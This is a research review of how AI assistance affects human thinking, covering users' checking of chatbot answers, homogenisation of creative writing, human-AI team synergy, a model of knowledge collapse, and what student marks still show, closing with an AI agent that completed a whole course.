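Higher confidence among AI users does not by itself show this illusion. Shaw and Nave asked people how sure they were of their answers, including those taken from the AI, as did Marcoccia and colleagues. A person can be sure that a chatbot is right and still know that she couldn't have solved the problem herself. To detect the illusion, researchers have to ask people what they think they can do or explain without the AI, then test them.

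The evidence on how AI use affects students' confidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with ChatGPT but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prather and colleagues in which students using AI tools were more confident and finished faster, but had trouble debugging and explaining their own solutions. Students may not realize they can't explain their code until someone asks them to.

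### Checking in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions and may know a lot about them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots up to late 2025. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer that could have been checked. The user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases, and carried on without doing so in the rest.

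These conversations, like OpenAI's records of scientists' messages, don't show checking done outside the chat. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, though she has only asked the same chatbot again. Checking outside the chat was also harder than it looked, because about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written-out web address.

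Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. Students who used AI more said they reflected less on their coursework, cared less about understanding it and thought less critically. The link was strongest for reflection, where students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Neither experience with AI nor seniority at university weakened these links.

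The survey also found that students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers used AI more heavily. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that these students, whom universities tend to regard as well prepared, are especially prone to disengaging. The researchers describe a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating to AI weakens students' ability to work alone, which leads them to delegate more.

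But the students answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't establish which came first. Students who never liked reflecting on their coursework may simply find AI more useful. The students also rated their own thinking, and heavy users might describe themselves as less reflective because they feel guilty about using AI. Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. For the link between AI use and the need for understanding, the estimate of −0.21 falls outside its confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.34.

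People's stated trust in an AI may also be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a small experiment with an interface that set out the evidence behind an AI's claims. Participants said they trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the AI's answers did not change significantly.

Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, has the same limits. Workers who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. Choudhuri and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that trust leads people to accept AI output with little scrutiny, but the findings could equally reflect workers sensibly spending less effort on tasks that the AI does well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need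 to know how often the AI was wrong on those tasks and whether the workers noticed.

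## Originality and the writer's own voice

The bat and ball problem has one right answer, so nothing is lost if everyone reaches it, whereas a story or a business problem has many good answers. If thirty students ask the same chatbot for a story idea, each may write a better story than she would have written alone, but all thirty may have much the same plot. Researchers call this growing similarity between different people's work homogenisation.

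AI could therefore make each person's work more original but also more like everyone else's. Whether people remain as creative once they no longer have the AI is a separate question.

### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers usually compare texts with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is:

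cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here |**a**| is the length of the vector **a**. The result is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers calculate this for every pair of texts and take the average. Many then subtract the average from 1 and report the difference as diversity.

In an invented example, three students each write a story alone, then another with a chatbot that suggests a family's sea voyage to all of them. Two numbers describe each story's content, one for how much it is about adventure and one for how much it is about family. Readers also rate each story out of 10.

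| Student | Story alone | Rating | Story with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 6 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 5 | (0.28, 0.96) | 6 |
| Cleo | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 7 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity of Ana's and Ben's AI stories is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80.

| Pair | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.60 | 0.96 |
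| Ben and Cleo | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Every student's rating went up, but the average similarity almost doubled. Nobody could see this from the ratings, or from any one story.

Different embedding models give different scores for the same texts, so a score of 0.47 in one study isn't equivalent to 0.47 in a study that used another model. Greater diversity isn't always better, either, because an off-topic essay also makes the set more diverse.

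### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known experiment on this is in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI.

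Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and its prospects as a published book. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a short creativity test, which involved naming ten words as different from each other as possible. Writers who had done well on the test gained almost nothing.

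Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about a tenth of that range. They compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

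The difference is much larger when AI does all the work. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of six contributors, who planned, drafted, and then reviewed and revised twice. Some chains were made up of people and others of separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the AI stories more creative than the human ones (5.10 out of 7 against 4.35), but the AI stories were much less diverse (0.19 against 0.53). Two AI chains given the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

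People and AI also edited differently. About 14% of people's changes removed something from the story, such as a character, and another 8% transformed it. The AI mostly paraphrased or elaborated on what was already there. Li and colleagues note that paraphrasing can raise measured diversity without changing the plot, so the AI stories may be even more alike than their diversity score suggests.

However, some of the human diversity came from confusion. One person ignored the plan and wrote about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next reviser turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness, which brought the story back to the prompt and raised its creativity rating from 3.75 to 5.75. Human chains lost 0.11 of their diversity over the two revisions, and at least in this case, losing diversity improved the story.

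Researchers have also found homogenisation in other kinds of writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an early experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone or with a language model. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, were less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models preserve a text's main content but make the writing simpler and more uniform.

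### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

An experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan found no clear homogenisation (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, August 2026). OpenAI took part in the research. Two of the researchers work there, a third did so while contributing to the study, and a fourth was a paid contractor.

In November 2025, the students had up to 180 words to recommend ways to make alumni more aware of the university's merchandise shop and more likely to use it. Some classes had access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, some received training in causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither. The training, a short game, taught students to explain why a cause should produce its effect and when it might not. Master's students graded the recommendations from 1 to 5, and students with neither ChatGPT nor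 training averaged about 2.09.

| Measure | Effect of ChatGPT alone | Effect of training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | +0.86 points | None, or slightly negative |
| Number of ideas | More than +0.5 SD | Smaller increase |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | Small increase | About +0.5 SD |
| Distance from other students' main ideas | No clear change | Increase |
| Explaining why an idea would work | No clear change | +0.55 SD |

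Students who had both training and ChatGPT scored about as well as those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were about as varied as those of students with training alone. So ChatGPT did not stop students from using what they had just learned.

The grades are a poor measure of originality. When Asirvatham and colleagues held other features constant, answers that differed more from everyone else's received lower grades. ChatGPT also moved students' recommendations closer to those of three experts, including the shop's manager. That is an improvement for someone who wants a competent marketing plan, but a student with an unusual idea would have had little reason to submit it.

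The finding on similarity is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each student's main idea with those of all other participants, including students without ChatGPT, whereas Doshi and Hauser compared stories within each group. So answers written with ChatGPT could have resembled one another more without appearing much closer to the average participant's. The researchers also assigned whole classes to conditions, and three or four classes per condition are too few to rule out a modest effect.

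Still, Contractor and Reyes also found evidence against homogenisation, as Middlebury students' essays were no more alike when they had AI access. In both studies, students were given a specific subject, which may leave less room for convergence. Students asked how to promote a university shop may suggest discounts and social media with or without ChatGPT, while people free to write about anything start with more varied ideas.

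OpenAI's own account, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), adds that students weren't simply handing their assignments over to ChatGPT. The experiment can't establish that, because Asirvatham and colleagues did not trace how students arrived at their answers. They say they cannot tell whether students learned anything from ChatGPT or merely got better text from it.

### Creativity after the AI is gone

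In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested unassisted creativity in two experiments with 1,100 people. In the first, 460 people had two minutes at a time to list creative uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. For each of three objects, GPT-4o gave one group seven ideas and another group seven general strategies for finding ideas, while a third group had no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object without help.

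People's ideas were no more original while they had the AI's help, as scored by a program trained on human ratings. The AI's ideas scored nearly half a point higher on a five-point scale than those of the people who saw them, so people evidently didn't copy them all. That may also be why the ideas of people who had the AI's help were no more alike than those of the group without AI.

After the AI was taken away, people who had seen its ideas did about as well as those who had never had AI, but people who had seen its strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike. In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received related words as hints later solved a smaller share of puzzles alone than people without AI, by 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

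In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, hints prevented the harm that full solutions caused. The results may differ because a hint about one equation can help with the next, while words related to "shelf" are useless for another puzzle. A general strategy could help with any object, but people who have two minutes may spend too much of that time trying to apply it. Explanatory use therefore isn't automatically better for people's later work.

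These experiments also provide little evidence about lasting effects on creativity. The test came about a minute after people had last seen the AI, so they may still have been thinking about its strategies. Kumar and colleagues provide evidence of short-lived interference, but this doesn't show that using a chatbot for a year makes people less creative.

### Brain activity, memory and ownership

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the study that drew most attention to AI and writing, had 54 people write essays in three sessions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and estimated connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked.

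Kosmyna and colleagues found that brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote essays without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who had used ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands when they wrote without tools. The researchers call the possible long-term harm of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

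Their text analysis found that essays within each group resembled one another in phrasing, topics and the names they mentioned. Since this was true of all three groups, it isn't by itself evidence that ChatGPT made essays more alike.

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that other scientists soon warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect would require about 159 participants. The more usual standard of an 80% chance would require about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies can detect large effects but tend to exaggerate them. Some comparisons of essays on particular topics used only two to four essays per group.

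Their objections to the EEG analysis are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. If the groups didn't differ, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 false positives. The researchers also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count doesn't measure overall brain activity. ChatGPT users also had more of these connections than unaided writers in one frequency band. Even a real drop in connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

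In the fourth session, participants wrote about topics they had already covered, and no group repeated a topic with its original tool, so practice could explain some of the changes. According to Stanković and colleagues, the study's results and discussion sections also contradict each other about which group quoted its essays better.

The critics accept that ChatGPT users were worse at quoting their essays in the main sessions. Search-engine users quoted theirs about as well as people without tools, so using a tool doesn't cause the problem by itself. If ChatGPT supplied many of the words, a simple explanation is the generation effect, in which people remember words they produce themselves better than words they read. But a person can forget her exact sentences and still understand her argument. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments but did not report the results.

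Writers who report little ownership of an essay may simply be describing it accurately. Someone who let ChatGPT write half her essay should feel that less of it is hers. This matters to anyone who values authenticity, but it isn't a sign that ChatGPT damaged her thinking.

### Prompting, switching models and drafting first

If AI makes people's work more alike, a writer might ask it for something less typical. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested several ways of getting more variety from models. They first had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, in the form "It feels like … This is because …". They then asked three models to do the same task while playing each of these people, with details such as age, education and first language in the prompt.

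Every set of AI metaphors was more uniform than every human set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied of the three models, reached about 75% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Having the models write in the participants' native languages and then translate made the metaphors more varied, but still less varied than the human sets. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also helped only up to a point. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o mini became even more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

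Switching models may not help much either. Jiang and colleagues, whom Dong and Yakura cite, found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. But Dong and Yakura tested each model separately, so they didn't test whether a class whose members used several models, and prompted them in their own ways, would produce more varied work than a class that shared one model.

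The evidence for drafting first is stronger. In the human part of the experiment, some people received metaphors from GPT-4o before they wrote, while others wrote their own metaphor and then received suggestions for explaining it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | Own metaphor, AI suggests explanations |
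|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura conclude that diversity survives if people supply the ideas and AI refines the expression. The part about ideas is almost true by design, because people in the last column wrote each metaphor before the AI offered anything for it. Their whole answers, including the explanations, were still more alike than answers written without AI. Similarity rose by 0.046, compared with 0.028 for people who had received AI metaphors, though this difference could be due to chance. Someone who drafts first may therefore keep her own idea but lose some of her own voice when she accepts the AI's wording.

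The story chains provide a stronger test because the AI could have made a person's idea more generic at a later stage. Li and colleagues had people do one stage of a chain and AI do the others. When a person wrote the plan and AI drafted the story and revised it twice, the finished stories were still more diverse than those from all-AI chains and about as creative. Having people revise also increased diversity but lowered creativity ratings. Having people write or review the draft made much less difference to diversity.

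This is some of the first direct evidence for Fourie's advice to put one's own ideas into rough words before turning to AI. But it concerns the variety of the finished stories, not whether the planners learned more or were better at judging the AI's text. The study also had only 24 chains with human planners, all using an older model.

Individual writers may have little reason to follow the advice. Readers in Dong and Yakura's experiment rated native speakers' metaphors 4.8 points higher on a 100-point scale for novelty and surprise when the AI had suggested ideas, and 2.9 points higher when it had only suggested explanations. Dong and Yakura argue that AI ideas improve the weakest metaphors but not the best ones. The results for non-native speakers fit that claim, but native speakers' best metaphors also gained about 4.5 points.

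Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, and readers rated the two groups about equally. Dong and Yakura recommend that people think in their own language and translate late, as the philosophy student's classmate did with her Spanish argument. The evidence that the language itself matters is slight. Non-native speakers who used AI chose which language to work in, and similarity was 0.421 for those who chose their native language and 0.427 for those who chose English.

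## Solving problems in teams that include AI

A team of a person and an AI can do worse than its better member would alone. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 90%, and the doctor using the AI diagnoses 85%. The AI has helped the doctor a great deal, but more diagnoses would be right if the AI decided alone.

Researchers therefore use two standards. A pair achieves human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. (Augmentation here means a result, though some studies use the word for an explanatory use of AI.) The doctor and her AI meet the first standard by 25 points and miss the second by 5. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI improves her decisions. If the AI could decide alone, the hospital also needs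 to know whether adding the doctor improves the results.

### When a person improves on the AI

A person can correct the AI's mistakes, but she can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. In 100 cases, the hospital's AI gets 90 right. If the doctor corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly overrules it 8 times, the pair gets 90 + 3 − 8 = 85 right. More generally, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils:

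Pair's accuracy = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *sp*

A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *sp*, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers the person spoils by changing them to wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its mistakes must spoil fewer than one in 18 of its right answers. If it is right 99% of the time, she must spoil fewer than one in 198. So the pair finds it harder to beat the AI as the AI improves, unless people also get better at telling when it is wrong.

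In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. At these rates, even if they had corrected every wrong answer they rejected, they could have been more accurate than the AI alone only if it was right less than about 73% of the time.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) applies conditions of this kind to seven clinical case studies, some with simulated AI. The AI could correct human mistakes in all seven, but four of the pairings did not achieve synergy. In those four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians were on their own, and the clinicians did not catch enough of its mistakes.

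### Results from hundreds of experiments

The broadest test of both standards comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. In 2024 they pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026 they repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
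| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 SD | +0.53 SD |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 SD | −0.35 SD |

In both estimates, the average human-AI pair did better than the person alone, but not better than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2026 estimate is lower, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, includes the earlier estimate, so the difference doesn't mean that people have become worse at working with AI.

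*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, in the first analysis, collaboration worked better when the person started out stronger than the AI, and people often made a stronger AI's results worse. In the second, people gained most over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner. These findings are compatible. In the example, the doctor gains 25 points by working with the AI, even though she lowers its accuracy by 5.

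Only 171 of the comparisons in the 2026 analysis, from 54 experiments, measured how the AI performed alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The second standard is also slightly unfair to pairs, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the pair has to beat whichever one happened to score higher.

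Doctors with access to a language model can do worse at diagnosis than the model alone. In a 2024 trial, fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases, and half of them could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

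Pairs in the 2026 analysis did better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways and they examined many features of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests a different approach, which is to tell people whether their answers were right and have the AI explain its advice. Feedback might help people learn when to overrule an AI.

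### Learning a skill before using AI

If synergy depends on catching the AI's mistakes, students may need to learn a subject before they can add anything to an AI's work. Gašević (2026) advised "Learn first, work with AI later" in *GenAI for human skill development and assessment*, a talk at an OECD conference. He described a randomised trial in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients.

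*AI self-replacement*, Sadki's report on the conference, adds that the trial lasted nearly a semester. Students who had AI from the start did no better than the AI alone. Only students who had developed their clinical reasoning before getting AI achieved synergy.

Neither the slides nor Sadki's report gives the number of students, their scores or the model, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Students who matched the AI may still have done far better than they would have alone. The accounts also don't show whether both groups spent the same time practising diagnosis. If the students who learned first practised more, the extra practice rather than the order could explain their advantage.

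Gašević calls the idea that synergy requires high human skill a "core assumption" of his framework. The formula above makes it plausible, since a novice can seldom tell which of the AI's diagnoses to reject. But this doesn't mean novices should work without AI when patients' health is at stake. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI support during the diagnosis of endocrinology cases helped less experienced doctors most. The AI may have suggested diseases they hadn't considered. A hospital might therefore give junior doctors AI on the ward and have them practise without it in training.

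### Working with colleagues and classmates

Most workplace problems involve several people, so AI may also change what colleagues contribute to one another. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Their 2025 working paper compares the quality of the results with that of people working alone without AI:

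| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 SD |
| Two people | +0.24 SD | +0.39 SD |

Adding a second person raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague would have. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a more even mix.

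Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, which is a reason not to conclude from these averages alone that one employee with AI can replace two without it. The experiment also covered a single short project, so it can't measure what colleagues learn from each other over years of working together. And since the comparison doesn't include the AI's own ideas, it can't establish synergy.

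In classrooms, discussion is often the purpose of group work. A group that gets a good answer from a chatbot in the first minute may have little left to discuss. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Sadki reports that Nikol Rummel and Sebastian Strauss, who reviewed research on generative AI in collaborative learning, found only two experiments that measured what students learned about the subject.

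*From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes two courses in which groups reasoned together first and consulted AI at two set points. When students were asked whether the timing of a group's AI use matters for learning, 49% said it makes a big difference and 41% said it sometimes does. These are opinions from students whose teachers had built the courses around the idea that timing matters. They don't show whether the groups talked more than they would have with AI available throughout.

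Rummel suggests giving students different prompts, so that they get conflicting answers and have to reconcile them. This would at least prevent three colleagues from all copying the same AI and never disagreeing.

### Fewer public questions and answers

When a programmer asks a colleague for help, both may learn something. If she posts the question on Stack Overflow, a public website for programming questions, thousands of strangers can learn from the answers too. If she asks a chatbot, she may get an answer sooner, but nobody else can find it.

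The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) cite this figure, from a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and add that programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis rather than stopped reasoning. Outsiders would still lose access to that reasoning. But some of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered many times, which would be a smaller loss.

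*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. Still, each researcher can gain from working where data are plentiful while science as a whole explores less.

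### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such individual gains could destroy shared knowledge. The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and in the model, knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

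People who work to understand their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work. The AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge. Better advice therefore leads people to work less hard, and so they add less to general knowledge.

The stock also goes out of date, because diseases and technologies change. Its size in the next period is:

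*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [1/(*X*ₜ + *N*ₜ) + Σ²]

Here *X* measures how precisely people know the general facts, *N* is the precision their effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If *X* is 4, *N* is 1 and Σ² is 0.05, then *X* stays at 4, because 1/(1/(4 + 1) + 0.05) = 4. If AI then halves people's effort, *N* falls to 0.5 and *X* gradually shrinks to about 2.9.

It would shrink further. Effort pays off less when people know less in general, so they cut back again. Whether this continues until nothing is left depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%.

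The critical elasticity is 4. When the stock is very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and the reward for effort to about 71% (1/√2). With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to (1/√2)⁴, or exactly a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With a higher elasticity, they cut their effort further, and a small stock shrinks to nothing.

Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but creates no such trap. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI is accurate enough, every community does. In both cases, given a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare is highest at some intermediate level of AI accuracy, because beyond that level the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

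| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge | General knowledge clearly helps, but "worthless" is a simplification |
| People add to public knowledge while solving their own problems | Observed on Stack Overflow |
| People make less effort when AI gives them answers | Observed, for example in Chinese pupils' homework times |
| General knowledge goes out of date | True of software and medicine, but not of a proved theorem |
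| AI adds no general knowledge | False in some fields |
| The elasticity of effort is above 4 (needed for the trap) | Not measured |

Researchers can't estimate the missing elasticity from the homework data. Pupils spent about 30% less time per assignment, but nobody knows how much AI had reduced the reward for effort. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring a different elasticity, that of effort with respect to AI accuracy. To compare the result with 4, researchers would still need to work out how accuracy changes the reward for effort.

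They also point out that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, and so add to public knowledge. If most people did, the model's mechanism would fail. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each generation completely with the next, leaving out older people who pass on what they know. Schools and professions keep people learning even when the immediate reward is small. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less responsive to incentives.

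The assumption about AI's own contribution is the most doubtful. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins, and AI systems now also do research-level mathematics. In an extension of the model where AI generates some general knowledge itself, human effort still falls, but the stock of general knowledge no longer drops to zero. The results hold only if AI is an imperfect substitute for human learning, so the model is least informative about a future in which AI does most research better than people.

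The model implies a drastic policy. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes it as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Agentic AI here means AI that gives advice tailored to a person's situation or acts on it. A cap would give patients worse advice now to prevent a collapse that depends on a number no one has measured. Better sharing of human knowledge is a much safer policy because, in the model, it raises welfare whatever that number is.

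In a companion model from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an AI that pools information and updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning, but several systems trained on local or specialised data can.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Some people expect the human contribution to disappear as AI improves, while others expect it to shift to choosing problems and judging results. Sadki reports that Yuko Harayama of the Global Partnership on AI argued at the OECD conference that researchers should see their role as evaluating solutions rather than generating them.

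Experiments on synergy can't test whether people choose problems well, because the researchers choose the problems. Other evidence suggests that people can contribute at this stage but may not keep doing so. In Li and colleagues' story chains, human plans made the finished stories more varied. But the scientists in OpenAI's records often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

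People have more results to judge. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model by Grafström in which AI takes over some academic tasks but creates others, such as verification, so researchers may end up working more. But people don't become good at checking just because they have more to check. The doctors in the 2024 trial could judge the model's suggestions, yet they did barely better than doctors without it. People can also fail to learn how to judge results, as Shen and Tamkin's engineers did when they fell furthest behind on questions about debugging.

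For problems with a clear right answer, the evidence better supports the first view. A person who can't tell when a very accurate AI is wrong will usually make its results worse by intervening. The hospital may still want to keep her in charge because she is accountable for the decision, but it has no reason to expect more correct diagnoses as a result.

People can still add something if they make different mistakes from the AI. Song and colleagues, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, compared leading models from four companies and found that their errors in chemistry and physics were strongly correlated, with correlations above 0.8. A second model asked to check the first would therefore miss many mistakes. A person may have information that neither model has, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient.

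She could preserve that advantage by recording her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that teams decide in advance when to collect such independent judgements, how to investigate disagreements and when to accept the AI's answer automatically. A laboratory can sometimes settle a disagreement by running an experiment, which tests both the person's judgement and the AI's.

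## What student work still shows about the student

A hospital that counts on a doctor to catch an AI's mistakes needs to know what she can do on her own. Part of its evidence is her degree, which rests on marks for work she did as a student. Examiners can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from the work they mark. A mark is valid for a purpose if the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it.

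When a student writes an essay at home, this inference has three steps:

1. The student did the work, with no more help than the rules allow.
2. The mark reflects the quality of the work.
3. The essay is a fair sample of the abilities the course is meant to teach, so a student who did well on it would do well on similar tasks.

Suppose the philosophy student submits the chatbot's essay on blame and forgetting and gets 75 out of 100. The mark may be accurate, and anyone who could write that essay could probably write other good ones. But she didn't write it, so the mark is no evidence of what she can do alone.

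Grades at the University of California, Berkeley suggest that this is common. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a study there of more than 500,000 grades. In courses with a lot of writing or programming, the share of top A grades has risen 13 percentage points since ChatGPT's launch. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, with no comparable gain in supervised exams. More generous marking could also raise grades, but there is no obvious reason it would affect homework and not exams.

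For some jobs, employers could reasonably reply that assisted performance is what counts, because graduates will have AI at work. But if the chatbot did nearly all the work, the mark would have been much the same whoever handed it in, so it can't help an employer choose between applicants. Ma Yonghong of Beihang University interviewed 20 supervisors and 30 students at ten leading Chinese universities. *AI时代，大学如何倒逼学生夺回“思考主权”* (樊, 2026) reports that many of the supervisors complained that several doctoral students had submitted almost identical research proposals.

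### Agents that complete whole courses

A student who uses a chatbot to do an online course still has to copy each task into it and hand in the result. AI agents, language models that can operate other software by themselves, remove even that work. Earlier in 2026, Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that students could hand over his entire university course to an agent, which did every assignment, answered the questions and took part in the discussions. Yan concluded that the learner didn't need to think at all. *AI与人* (张, 2026) retells the test from a report in *Nature*.

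The retelling includes neither marks nor the model's name, so the test shows that an agent could finish the course but not how well. According to the retelling, Yan used agentic AI to set up the course. If the same system wrote the tasks and completed them, they may have suited it unusually well.

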